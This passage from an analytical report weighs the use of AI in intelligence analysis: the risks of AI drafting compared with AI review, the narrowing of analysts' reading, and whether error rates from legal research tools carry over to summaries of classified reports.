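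The report draws on workshops in Washington and Canberra, so it is good evidence of what practitioners and technologists expected, but it does not measure how much time AI saves or how many errors it makes. Analysts become experts partly by reading reports that seem only loosely relevant, and the practitioners worried that an AI tool could filter these out. They also worried about letting policymakers question a chatbot directly, since its answers would skip the layers of review a finished report goes through.

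Human analysts do not always meet the standards either. In February 2026, the director of the CIA ordered the agency to retract or substantially revise 19 reports because they did not meet tradecraft standards and were not independent of politics (CIA, 2026). The president's intelligence advisory board had identified them in a review of hundreds of reports from the previous decade. The reports reviewed were not a random sample, so the review cannot be used to estimate a human error rate to compare with AI's.

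Using AI to review a draft seems much safer than using it to write one. A mistaken objection wastes a few minutes of the analyst's time but leaves the report unchanged, while an unsupported sentence stays in the report unless someone removes it. Some of the directives' rules are easy to check automatically, such as the ban on giving a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, but judging whether two reports really come from different sources is much harder.

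Wider reading is also valuable when the system gives analysts a list of reports to read instead of a finished summary. Missing a report is still a problem, but the model has less opportunity to change what a source said. The Special Competitive Studies Project's report suggests that when nobody can fully explain an AI system's reasoning, analysts should treat the system as a source and assess its track record as they would a human source's. Agencies would then need to record when the system was right.

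A slow report can also fail its reader as surely as an inaccurate one, and Directive 203 lists timeliness among its five main standards. Former CIA analyst Schlickenmaier warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, an article in the CIA's journal, that the intelligence agencies could become obsolete if they do not change, though this is a forecast.

### How far the legal results carry over

There appears to be no public error rate for AI-written intelligence summaries. Agencies may hold relevant figures, because Directive 203 requires them to evaluate their finished reports against the standards. Legal work differs from intelligence work in important ways, so the legal tests are an imperfect substitute, even though lawyers also need exact sources and their mistakes have serious consequences.

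| | Legal research | Intelligence summary |
|---|---|---|
| What a source can establish | A court's ruling can itself settle what the law is | A report is only evidence of what happened |
| Typical answer | Often stated in a case or statute | Usually a judgment based on several reports |
| Deliberate deception | Rarely a problem in published rulings | A constant possibility |
| Who can check the citation | The judge and the other side | Only people with access to the report |

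The Stanford test found tools relying on the wrong documents and misreporting the right ones, and a model could make the same errors with classified reports. Without these errors, a summary of a current ruling from the right court will usually state the law correctly, but a summary of the port official's account could still be wrong about what was in the trucks.

The rates do not carry over to intelligence summaries, and the Stanford figures are out of date even for legal tools. The rate for intelligence summaries could be higher because they combine hedged and conflicting reports. It could also be lower if the system retrieves short reports in a standard format, each with a description of its source, since these are easier to read accurately than a long court opinion.
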